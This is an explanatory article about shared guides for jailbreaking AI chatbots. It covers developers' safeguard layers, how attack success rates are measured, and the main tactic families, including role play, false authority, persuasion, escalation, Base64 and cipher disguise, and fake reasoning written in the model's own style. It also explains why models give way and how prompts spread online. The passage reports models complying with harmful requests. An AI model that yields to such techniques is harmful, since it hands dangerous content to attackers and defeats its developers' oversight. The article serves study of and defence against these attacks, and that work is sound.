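# Guides to Manipulating AI Systems: How They Spread, the Harm They Enable and How Developers Respond

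## What is a manipulation guide for an AI system?

A manipulation guide is a shared text that gives other people one or more reusable ways to get an AI model to break the rules set by the company that built it. Under such rules, a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude should decline to write ransomware or explain how to make a bomb, for example. People have looked for ways around these rules since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and many have published what they found. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,405 prompts written for this purpose from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. The collection covers little more than ChatGPT's first year.

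A prompt of that kind is a single text to paste into a chat. A guide also includes a named method, the models it is meant for, a claimed success rate, and advice for when the method fails. It is updated once the developer has fixed the vulnerability.

### What stands between a request and an answer

A chatbot is an application built around a large language model, a system that continues text one small piece at a time. The user types a prompt, and the application usually places a system prompt before it, containing standing instructions from whoever runs the service. Developers also add safeguards, meaning everything they use to prevent misuse. In a July 2026 draft scheme for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lists four layers of safeguards: safety training, safety classifiers, access controls and monitoring.

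Safety training changes the model itself. Usually, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they rated well, including refusals of harmful requests. In adversarial training, developers also write their own attacks and train the model to handle them. Developers need specific examples to train against, so the model may still answer a harmful request that looks unlike any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, in which developers keep patching and attackers keep finding new methods.

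Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during the conversation and block those they judge harmful. They sometimes block harmless content and miss harmful content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, the company sets the classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and accepted that many of them would be false positives, meaning harmless requests that get blocked. When a request is blocked, the user sees a notice and an older, less capable model answers instead.

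Access controls limit what an AI system will answer according to who is asking. The same question can be innocent from one person and dangerous from another, so a system that looks only at the wording will refuse some legitimate users and help some bad ones. For this reason, Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* for checking users' credentials before releasing answers in risky fields such as advanced virology. Companies already do a rougher version of this. Anthropic's Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and at launch Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme has graduated tiers, with stricter vetting for more permissive models.

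Monitoring mostly happens afterwards. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes summarizing individual interactions, then searching the summaries for problems that show only across a whole account. At OpenAI, trained staff review conversations flagged by automated systems, and the company can ban a user's account and any others they hold. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also lists attempts to circumvent its safeguards among the uses it may prohibit, so someone who follows a guide can lose their account even if their question was harmless.

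Developers call this stacking of imperfect layers defence in depth, and it limits what a report that a guide "works" can show. A user who gets an answer knows that the model and the classifiers let the request through, but not whether monitoring detected it later.

### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Metz (2023) notes in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* that the word comes from phones. Owners of iPhones "jailbroke" them to install apps of their own choosing. Some writers use "bypass" to mean the same thing.

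Jailbreaks differ widely in how much they unblock. In Anthropic's account of Fable 5, a minor jailbreak gets an answer from inside the safety margin, where the classifier blocks requests as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Definitions of "universal" vary somewhat. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, even in unrelated domains. A prompt that unblocked every kind of cyberattack and nothing else would clearly meet Anthropic's definition, but whether it met Hayum's would depend on how much weight one gives to working in other domains.

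Prompt injection is a separate problem that overlaps with this one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. A language model has no firm boundary between instructions and the material it is working on, so it may follow the hidden line even though the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

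*SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal, which is to obtain content the model was trained to refuse, and an injection by its mechanism, which is text from an attacker that overrides the instructions of the application or the user. The line in the CV is therefore an injection but not a jailbreak, since models are not trained to refuse to approve a candidate. A role-play prompt sent to a model with no system prompt can be a jailbreak, but it is not an injection because there are no instructions for it to override. Many texts are both, and the older literature does not separate the two terms. Shen and colleagues, for example, list prompt injection as one of the strategies used in jailbreak prompts.

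System prompt extraction means getting a chatbot to disclose its standing instructions. It is often easy. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study in which 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose) were vulnerable. The leaked text may be harmless in itself, but it can help an attacker if the operator included passwords, policies or technical details. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not try to prevent people from extracting them.

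Removing the safeguards of an open-weight model differs from jailbreaking because it changes the model itself rather than the prompt. Anyone can download the model's files and retrain it until it stops refusing. They can also run it outside the developer's control, without a classifier, an account or monitoring. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers of these models rarely report any measures to make them resistant to tampering, or any tests of how well they resist it.

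### From one prompt to a manual

The best-known early jailbreak was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which appeared soon after ChatGPT's launch. It was a block of text that a user put in front of a question. Hayum counts it as universal because people could add it to almost any request, whether about hacking, weapons or prohibited sexual content, and the model would answer. This made it worth sharing, since someone who had no idea why it worked could paste it in front of their own question.

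Collections followed within months. In early 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, opened Jailbreak Chat, a website of prompts taken from Reddit and other forums or written by Albert. Visitors could add prompts, try them, and vote on how well they worked. One prompt, described in Metz's article, asked the chatbot to play an evil confidant. It got lock-picking instructions out of the original model behind ChatGPT but worked only occasionally on the next model, GPT-4. Jailbreak Chat held 79 prompts when Shen and colleagues collected them, and it had stopped updating after May 2023.

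By then AIPRM, a browser extension with a million users, listed each prompt with its author, creation time, title and description. Most of the prompts were for ordinary work, but some were jailbreaks. From September 2023, prompt-sharing websites supplied most of the new jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues found. They also identified 28 accounts that had kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. Nearly all the parts of a guide existed at this point (names, authors, ratings and revisions), but they were scattered over several sites.

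A guide puts them in one document. Here is the table of contents of an invented one:

> **The Lantern Method, version 3.2**
>
> 1. What it gets you and what it doesn't
> 2. Models it works on, with the date of the last test
> 3. The text to paste
> 4. Success rate: 47 out of 50
> 5. If the model refuses
> 6. What changed since 3.1 (the March patch)
> 7. Readers' results

The third entry on its own is just a prompt. The second and sixth do the most to keep the guide useful over time, because a prompt stops working when the developer changes the model, and a maintained guide gets a new version. The fifth helps readers who would otherwise give up at the first refusal. A guide may also explain the technique behind its prompt. Hayum treats openly publishing a technique and openly publishing a prompt as different degrees of spread, because a reader who has only the technique still has some work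 to do. Anthropic uses the word "recipe" for a technique that an attacker can obtain and apply.

"Industry-style" is a fair description of this packaging, because the version numbers and troubleshooting make it resemble a trade manual. It is not an established technical term, and it doesn't indicate who wrote the guide or whether the method works.

The fourth entry is an untested claim. To test it, someone would have to run the prompt on a stated model with stated questions. Neither the claim nor such a test would show that a reader used the answers to hurt someone.

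### What a success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a jailbreak gets an answer the model should have refused, so 47 out of 50 is a rate of 94%. Many studies count questions instead of attempts and score a question as a success if any one of several attempts at it worked, which can make the rate much higher.

Suppose a jailbreak works on some question once in a hundred tries, and that each try is independent of the rest. The chance that *k* tries all fail is 0.99 to the power *k*, so the chance of at least one success is

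1 − 0.99^*k*

One try gives 1%. Ten tries give about 10%, and 392 tries give 98%. The jailbreak is the same throughout.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The study had drawn 392 responses per question with its own method and kept the most promising. It had drawn only one response per question with the rival, so the two percentages cannot show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also put another study's test questions to an older Llama model 50 times each, without a jailbreak. For 83% of the questions, at least one response counted as a success.

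Official figures need the same caution. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate would be about 7% per attempt. They probably aren't, since a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, but quoting the 50% figure without mentioning the 10 attempts would still badly mislead readers.

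A guide's measured success rate also depends on the questions and the model used to test it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful questions, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the set counted as successes with no jailbreak. It seems this was largely because many of the questions broke no rule. Shen and colleagues found that Dolly, an early open model, scored 86% on their forbidden questions without a jailbreak. An author who tests a guide on mild questions, or on a model that rarely refuses, can therefore report a high success rate even if the guide does nothing.

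Another AI model usually also has to decide which answers count as successful manipulation. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two chatbots each comply half the time and the judging model classifies 80% of each chatbot's answers correctly. It undercounts compliance for one chatbot and overcounts it for the other, so their measured rates are 46% and 60%.

Finally, a prompt's success rate can change when the model is updated. The five strongest prompts that Shen and colleagues tested reached a 95% success rate on the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they used. OpenAI then released an updated ChatGPT on November 6, 2023, and on that version about 71% of the prompts had success rates below 10%. Any success rates already posted with the prompts would not have reflected this change.

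## What do the guides teach, and why do models give way?

Individual prompts soon stop working, but the tactics behind them last longer. DAN already relied on role play, and in August 2026 researchers were still working out why role play gets past a model's safety training.

*SoK* describes a taxonomy by Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) that sorts jailbreaks into seven families by the way they get past safeguards. A rougher sorting into five is enough to follow the research on causes:

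- Role play and fiction give the model a character or a story in which the forbidden answer would seem to belong.
- With a claimed authority or purpose, the user asserts a job, a permission or a reason that would make the request legitimate if it were true.
- Social persuasion applies pressures that work on people, such as flattery, urgency or a sense of debt.
- Gradual escalation starts with requests the model will answer and moves in small steps towards one it would refuse.
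- Disguised wording hides what a request is about, for example in a code or a rare language, while leaving it readable to the model.

The families overlap, and each contains many variants. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) cites a count of forty persuasion techniques alone.

### Competing aims and gaps in training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways. Later researchers still start from this explanation.

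Wei and colleagues call one of them competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict. For example, it can add rules about the form of the answer that look harmless but leave little room for a refusal. Instruction training favours obeying the rules, and once the answer has begun cooperatively, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. When they inverted the rules in one attack of this type, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers to the requests in their set, so the content of the rules mattered, not just the extra text around the question.

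The other is mismatched generalization. Models learn their general abilities from a much larger and more varied body of text than developers use for safety training, so safety training doesn't cover everything they can do. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and answered harmful ones. Its safety training probably contained nothing similar. Disguised wording mostly exploits this gap, while role play mostly exploits competing aims.

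Wei and colleagues built new attacks from the two ideas and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Their test set included 32 requests from the developers' own red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The attacks drew on-topic answers to all 32, and to over 96% of the full set. The researchers did not score the answers for accuracy. They also argued that making models larger would not help, because a larger model has the same conflict between aims and may have more abilities that safety training misses.

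These results showed that the two ideas were useful for building attacks, which is indirect evidence about what happens inside a model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the account as a hypothesis and tries to refine it.

### What researchers found inside the models

Later studies looked at models' internal activity, and some of their findings fit the idea of competing aims. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) traces one type of jailbreak to a tension between a model's basic tendency to continue text and the tendency to refuse that safety training adds. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a similar case from the research behind Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Researchers tricked Claude into starting on bomb-making instructions, and internal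 features that promote grammatical, coherent text briefly overrode its safeguards before it refused to finish.

*Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) summarizes further findings that detecting harm and producing a refusal depend on separable parts of a model's internal activity, and that safety training can affect the first words of an answer more than the rest. A model could therefore detect that a request is harmful and still answer it.

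That seems to be what happens in role play. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They compared the model's internal states for the two at the request and at the start of the answer. When role play succeeded, the difference between harmful and harmless was still strong at the request but had shrunk by the start of the answer. Reversing selected changes inside the model brought the refusals back, so those changes were a cause of the model's compliance. They also found that a part of the role play with little effect alone could have a large effect when combined with the other parts, which may be one reason why guides supply a whole text to copy. The pattern held across three model families, but the most detailed analysis covers only Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight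 model.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) adds that the effect can wear off. The paper measures how far a model's internal state is from its default character as a helpful assistant. Playing a dealer in inside information moved the model Qwen 3 32B far from that default, but ordinary how-to questions gradually brought it back.

A model's response also depends on who the user appears to be. *Who's asking?* found that changing the model's picture of the user drew out harmful content more effectively than some direct attempts to suppress refusal. This is relevant when users claim authority, since a chatbot usually can't check what they say about themselves.

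### Do techniques that persuade people work on models?

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Call Me A Jerk*. The team included Robert Cialdini, the psychologist known for those principles. They asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to synthesize lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, neither of which is very dangerous.

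For each principle, Meincke and colleagues wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that didn't. In the authority condition, for example, the user reported that a world-famous AI developer had promised the model would help. In the control, the promise came from someone who knew nothing about AI. They ran each of the 28 combinations (two requests, seven principles and two versions) 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations. Another AI model judged that GPT-4o mini had complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of those with persuasion.

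Their larger follow-up study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before answering. Across 126,000 conversations involving requests for the synthesis of six regulated substances, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | GPT-4o mini, insult | GPT-4o mini, lidocaine | Three newer models, six substances |
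|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | 18.8% → 100% | 0.7% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |

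In the table's lidocaine rows, compliance with the control prompts ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%, even though they all asked the same question and none used persuasion. Incidental wording therefore affected GPT-4o mini's compliance at least as much as the principles did. With other control prompts, the 33.3% average could have been very different. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these results. When they added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect fell from about 39 percentage points to 28. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance only half the time, because in the other cases the model already complied or refused almost every time.

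The 2026 result is better supported. Compliance rose for all 21 pairings of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. But Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, so the study doesn't show whether persuasion would work on a model that always refuses. The three models were also the smaller ones in their families.

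Commitment had the largest effect in the newer study. In the commitment prompts, the model first answered an easier related request, which is a short form of gradual escalation. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites average success rates of 84% to 94% for longer versions, in which the jailbreak escalates over several turns.

Jordan's own experiment reversed the sequence on nine models, including larger ones. It used the door-in-the-face technique, in which the requester asks for too much, accepts the refusal and then asks for less. In the original field experiment on people, this raised compliance from 16.7% to 50%. Each of Jordan's 60 questions asked for a negative verdict on a class of real institution. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing a larger version of the request. The rate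 fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 58.8% to 43.3% for GPT-5.6 sol.

Jordan also tried the technique on refused requests from public test sets, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. It did not significantly increase compliance in any of the six models tested. So the technique can change what a model will give an opinion on, but Jordan found no sign that it works as a jailbreak.

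### Style outweighs source

A chatbot receives everything as a single stream of text, including its standing instructions, the user's messages, any web pages it opens and its own reasoning. Hidden tags mark the source of each part, and developers train the model to give some sources more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models rely more on a text's style than on its tags.

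To measure this, they put the same passages of ordinary web text inside each kind of tag and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the tags apart. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. With the tags in place, the probe gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words.

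Attackers can't change the tags, but they can imitate a style. Ye and colleagues added fake reasoning that imitated the target model's own to 313 harmful requests. They tried this on six OpenAI models that had answered at most 4% of such requests, whether asked plainly or with standard jailbreaks. The success rate averaged about 60%, and ranged from 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 models. When they rephrased the fake reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

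The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Plausible justifications succeeded 63% of the time, and absurd ones, such as citing the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time.

Stating where a text comes from can have a similar effect. Ye and colleagues tested an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. They hid a command in web pages the agent read and varied how the pages introduced it. The more the agent's internal activity resembled its response to a real user, the more often it obeyed, from 2% of attempts when the resemblance was lowest to 70% when it was highest.

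Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist known attacks largely because they have memorized the patterns. That would help explain why a revised guide can work after a developer has trained against the previous version. They probed only four models, all of moderate size, so it is unclear whether the largest models confuse sources as much.

### Why one guide can work on several products

A jailbreak written for one company's model often works on others, even though companies train their models separately. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) examined 33 jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models and found that two things predicted whether a jailbreak would transfer: how strongly it worked on the first model, and how similar the two models' internal representations of harmless prompts were. These representations are the patterns of activity that a text produces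 inside a model.

The researchers then tested whether similarity causes jailbreaks to transfer between models. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, which made the two more alike internally. When a Qwen model imitated a Gemma model, for example, their similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. After this training, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator worked more often on the original, even though the imitator had never seen the original's answers to harmful requests.

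Jailbreaks based on a persona transferred between models far more often than those based on ciphers. This is probably because models trained on similar human text represent ordinary language in similar ways, while how they handle a cipher depends more on chance. A guide that teaches role play should therefore work on more products than one that teaches ciphers.

Not every attack transfers between models, even when their representations are similar. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes attacks that act directly on a model's internal representations. They jailbroke the model they were made for but failed on others. Attacks in guides are more portable because they are written as text, which every chatbot can read. But a commercial chatbot may have classifiers in front of the model, and a prompt that transfers still has to get past them.

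### How far the word "manipulation" fits

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Claiming a false credential or inventing an emergency is manipulation in this sense, but gradual escalation may not involve any false statements.

The likeness to manipulating a person explains much of why models give way. Meincke and colleagues think the most plausible cause of their results is that models learn from human text, in which people defer to experts, return favours and keep their commitments. Human raters then reward answers that seem polite and cooperative. If this is right, someone with no technical knowledge could get past a safeguard using habits learned from dealing with people. Social rank seems to affect models too. Burton (2026) reports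 in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that AI agents with lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests in simulated conversations.

The comparison with a con artist is misleading when it implies that the model has been convinced of something. A con artist needs a believable story, but the fake reasoning in Ye and colleagues' tests worked about as well when it was absurd. People fooled by a story also usually fail to see the harm in what they are doing, whereas the models that Chowdhury and colleagues studied still registered the harm when they complied.

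People's responses to a persuasion technique also don't predict a model's. The door-in-the-face technique, which follows a refused large request with a smaller one, had opposite effects on models from different companies. People resist it once they recognize it, but none of the 5,400 replies Jordan collected using the technique mentioned a persuasion tactic, so the models on which it backfired showed no sign of having recognized it. Starting with a harmless question on the same topic, which might make a person more willing to comply, lowered compliance in all nine models.

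Disguised wording has no real equivalent in the manipulation of people, since nobody becomes more willing to help with a crime because the request is written in cipher. A developer who took the comparison with people literally might train a model to recognize flattery and false credentials but leave it just as vulnerable to ciphers and to text that sounds like its own reasoning.

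## Who writes the guides, and how do they spread?

Most of the people who found the early jailbreaks did so in their own time. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT was weeks old. They started with the people who posted most about breaking language models on Twitter, Discord and Slack, and asked each one to suggest others. The group included research scientists, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men. Inie and colleagues had invited twelve people who weren't men, and four accepted.

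The study used grounded theory, a method from sociology for describing an activity that nobody has yet described well, which starts from open questions instead of a hypothesis. The researchers asked participants what they called the activity, why they did it and how, and invited them to attack a model live on a shared screen. They labelled more than 2,000 passages from the recordings, sorted the labels into categories, and stopped recruiting once new interviews added little. They produced a catalogue of 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Grounded theory is meant to capture the range of things people do and deliberately leaves out counts, so the catalogue doesn't show which techniques were most popular.

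The activity didn't have an agreed name yet. Six participants called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming and only two called it jailbreaking. Others suggested alchemy or spellcasting.

Curiosity and fun were the main motives. One participant described a kind of trance of trial and error, in which they would spend an hour or two on a question they hadn't meant to start on. Another asked why it needed a purpose at all. Some had ethical reasons. One didn't want the public or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to believe that the company had its models under control. Another wanted to warn software developers against building products that these attacks could break. One wanted to be hired, a reason they called banal, and a few were already doing the work for pay.

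One participant estimated that the early scene had no more than a dozen active people on Twitter, who also met in group chats. Someone would post an odd result and the others would adapt it. Some participants collected other people's examples in blog posts, and one of these compilers was anxious not to take credit for others' findings. Professionals relied on the same public material. A participant on a company's red team recalled that when the team first had to test models that produce text, it started from scratch and did what Twitter users had been doing for months.

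Most participants had no system for storing their prompts or the models' answers, though many thought they should have one. Much of what the community knew was in scattered screenshots. An attack usually took between 15 minutes and an afternoon to develop, and the next update to the model could break it. A guide with a version number and a test date solves much of these problems.

All the participants said they meant no harm, but as Inie and colleagues acknowledge, people would be unlikely to tell an interviewer about a crime. The sample also consists of people who shared their work openly, so it leaves out anyone who kept a jailbreak private in order to use it.

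### Hobbyists, professionals and criminals

Hobbyists still write guides. *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) describes one who distributes jailbreaks for Claude through Reddit, a personal website and the code-sharing site GitHub.

Developers and security companies pay testers to attack models. Formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time of the interviews, but professional red teamers already had an invitation-only Slack workspace open to people from different employers. Paid testers can use the same methods as hobbyists. The main difference is who sees the results, since a tester can report a jailbreak to their employer without publishing it.

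Academic researchers usually do publish. Wei and colleagues built new attacks to test their two explanations of jailbreaks, described earlier. Others collect existing attacks. Shen and colleagues released the jailbreak prompts they had gathered, without the account names, and planned to update the collection twice a year. The collection lets developers and other researchers test models against real prompts, but it also puts prompts from 14 sources in one place, where anyone can find them.

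Many more people just want an answer that a chatbot has refused to give. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed UK adults in June and July 2024. It screened 3,270 people, of whom about 36% used a chatbot at least weekly, and analysed full answers from 906 of them. About a quarter of the 906 (231 people) had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, half of them more than once. If the sample is representative, roughly 9% of UK adults both use a chatbot at least weekly and have tried this.

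Of the regular users, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. Some gave more than one reason. One person was writing a book that contained a gory scene. Another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request, which would make the refusal a false positive.

The survey's definition of jailbreaking is so broad that it includes anyone who reworded a question once after a refusal, whether or not it worked. The 9% is therefore an estimate of how many people might have a use for a guide, and it does not measure how many had read or written one.

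Some guides serve a single kind of forbidden content. Shen and colleagues tested one such prompt from FlowGPT, a website where users share prompts, by adding a question about political campaign emails. ChatGPT would normally have answered, but with the prompt in place it refused, on the grounds that its sole purpose was to satisfy men's desires.

Ordinary users' attempts may not be very sophisticated. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) draws on 2.2 million conversations from public chatbot logs and from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker conference. It compares about 104,000 of them on measures such as variety of vocabulary, readability and predictability. Jailbreaks were barely more complex than normal conversations on any of these. But the study counted a conversation as a successful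 jailbreak if automated scoring rated both the user's and the chatbot's messages as toxic. A user and a chatbot swearing at each other could therefore count as a jailbreak, while a polite request for bomb-making instructions could count as normal. The result probably describes abusive chats better than it does the use of guides.

Criminals share guides too, but they seem mainly to read ones that other people wrote. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of cybercrime forums. Their main sample was 97,895 discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that matched a search for AI-related terms, and they read about 3,200 of these closely. They later added threads up to July 2026. Forum members asked for jailbreaks for ChatGPT and other mainstream chatbots and shared the ones they had. Hughes and colleagues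 found no community developing and refining prompts for writing malware, although they had thought one might form.

Even some sellers of criminal chatbots appear to have depended on public jailbreaks. People who said they had built one widely publicized product told a forum that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could match it with a well-known jailbreak. They had a motive for playing down the product, since they were complaining about the media attention. Hughes and colleagues looked only at underground cybercrime forums. Organized crime groups and government hackers may well write their own jailbreaks and have no reason to post them there.

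Forums of this kind also carry instructions that make jailbreaks unnecessary. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three of them for the names of uncensored open-weight models, which will answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. Of the 16,106 listings collected, 32 were about such models. Twenty of these promoted applications. In the other 12, skilled users explained how to build an application on one's own computer, for people who didn't want to pay for a criminal service. These explanations are guides to misusing AI, but not to manipulating a model into breaking its rules.

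One person can belong to several of these groups, at once or over time. For example, a hobbyist may get a job as a tester. Prompts can also pass between groups, and a criminal may copy one that a student wrote for fun. Readers usually can't tell from a guide's text which kind of author wrote it.

### Sorting the prompts of 2023

The interviews cover ChatGPT's first weeks. The best record of the rest of its first year is the collection by Shen and colleagues, which runs from December 2022 to December 2023. They collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreak prompts.

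The researchers identified jailbreak prompts by users' own labels, such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass" tags on Reddit and Discord posts. To check the labels, three people independently classified a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 ordinary ones, and agreed almost perfectly. Jailbreak prompts that users had not labelled could still have been counted as ordinary.

Jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens (words or parts of words), about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. They tended to get longer when OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT, but longer prompts were not clearly more successful in tests.

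Many of the prompts were versions of one another. To sort them, the researchers measured the edit distance between each pair, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one change. The researchers linked prompts that were similar enough, then used an algorithm to find groups with many links inside them and few to prompts outside them. This produced 131 groups.

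The study's "communities", a standard term in network analysis, are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. Strangers on different sites may have posted the prompts in a single cluster. Because the method compares wording, two prompts that use the same trick in different words would probably fall into different clusters.

About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these clusters on two sources over 42 days. The larger clusters averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. The earliest and most widespread cluster contained the original DAN prompt and its close relatives. It stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching ChatGPT against it.

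Authorship was just as uneven. Of the 803 accounts that posted at least one jailbreak prompt, 632 (79%) did so only once. The 28 accounts that posted jailbreak prompts over more than 100 days shared an average of nine each. The most prolific account, on Discord, shared 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days. Its owner refined the prompts, discussed strategy with other users and quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5 to newer models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

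This pattern suggests many casual contributors and a few maintainers, as in a lot of volunteer projects online. The numbers are for accounts, however, and one person can have several. The Jailbreak Chat website gave no account information.

### From chat servers to websites

In roughly the first eight months, jailbreak prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord before spreading elsewhere. The earliest DAN prompt in the collection appeared on January 8, 2023, on a Reddit forum for sharing prompts. Variants began appearing on other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later. Clusters of similar prompts reached websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

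One cluster took much longer to spread. Shen and colleagues named it "Anarchy" because its prompts tended to draw out unethical or amoral answers. It started on Discord and reached websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. The delay seems to have been deliberate. Users commenting on Discord explicitly asked each other not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

Sharing a jailbreak widely lets more people use it but also makes it easier for the developer to find and block. Authors who want recognition have a reason to post immediately, while those who want to keep using the jailbreak have a reason to wait. Users in the "Anarchy" cluster tried to share jailbreaks and keep using them by posting them only within a limited group, and this worked for more than three months.

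Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreak prompts. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, and several new clusters of prompts appeared there, two of them only on FlowGPT. Users had started to package a prompt with a model, so visitors could open a ready-made character and start typing. They began advertising these characters on Reddit and Discord.

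The move to websites was a move to one site, FlowGPT, which supplied every website prompt in the collection from September onwards. The collection has no prompts from the browser extension AIPRM after June or from Jailbreak Chat after May. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes Jailbreak Chat as maintained until 2024. If that is right, the collection may be missing some prompts from late 2023. Jailbreak Chat also briefly vetted uploads before listing them.

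Packaged characters spared users the work of copying a prompt from a Reddit post, choosing a model and finding out whether the prompt worked on it, because somebody else had already done this. Packaging also gave developers and researchers a single large site to watch. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to FlowGPT, whose security team opened an investigation.

### How well the shared prompts worked

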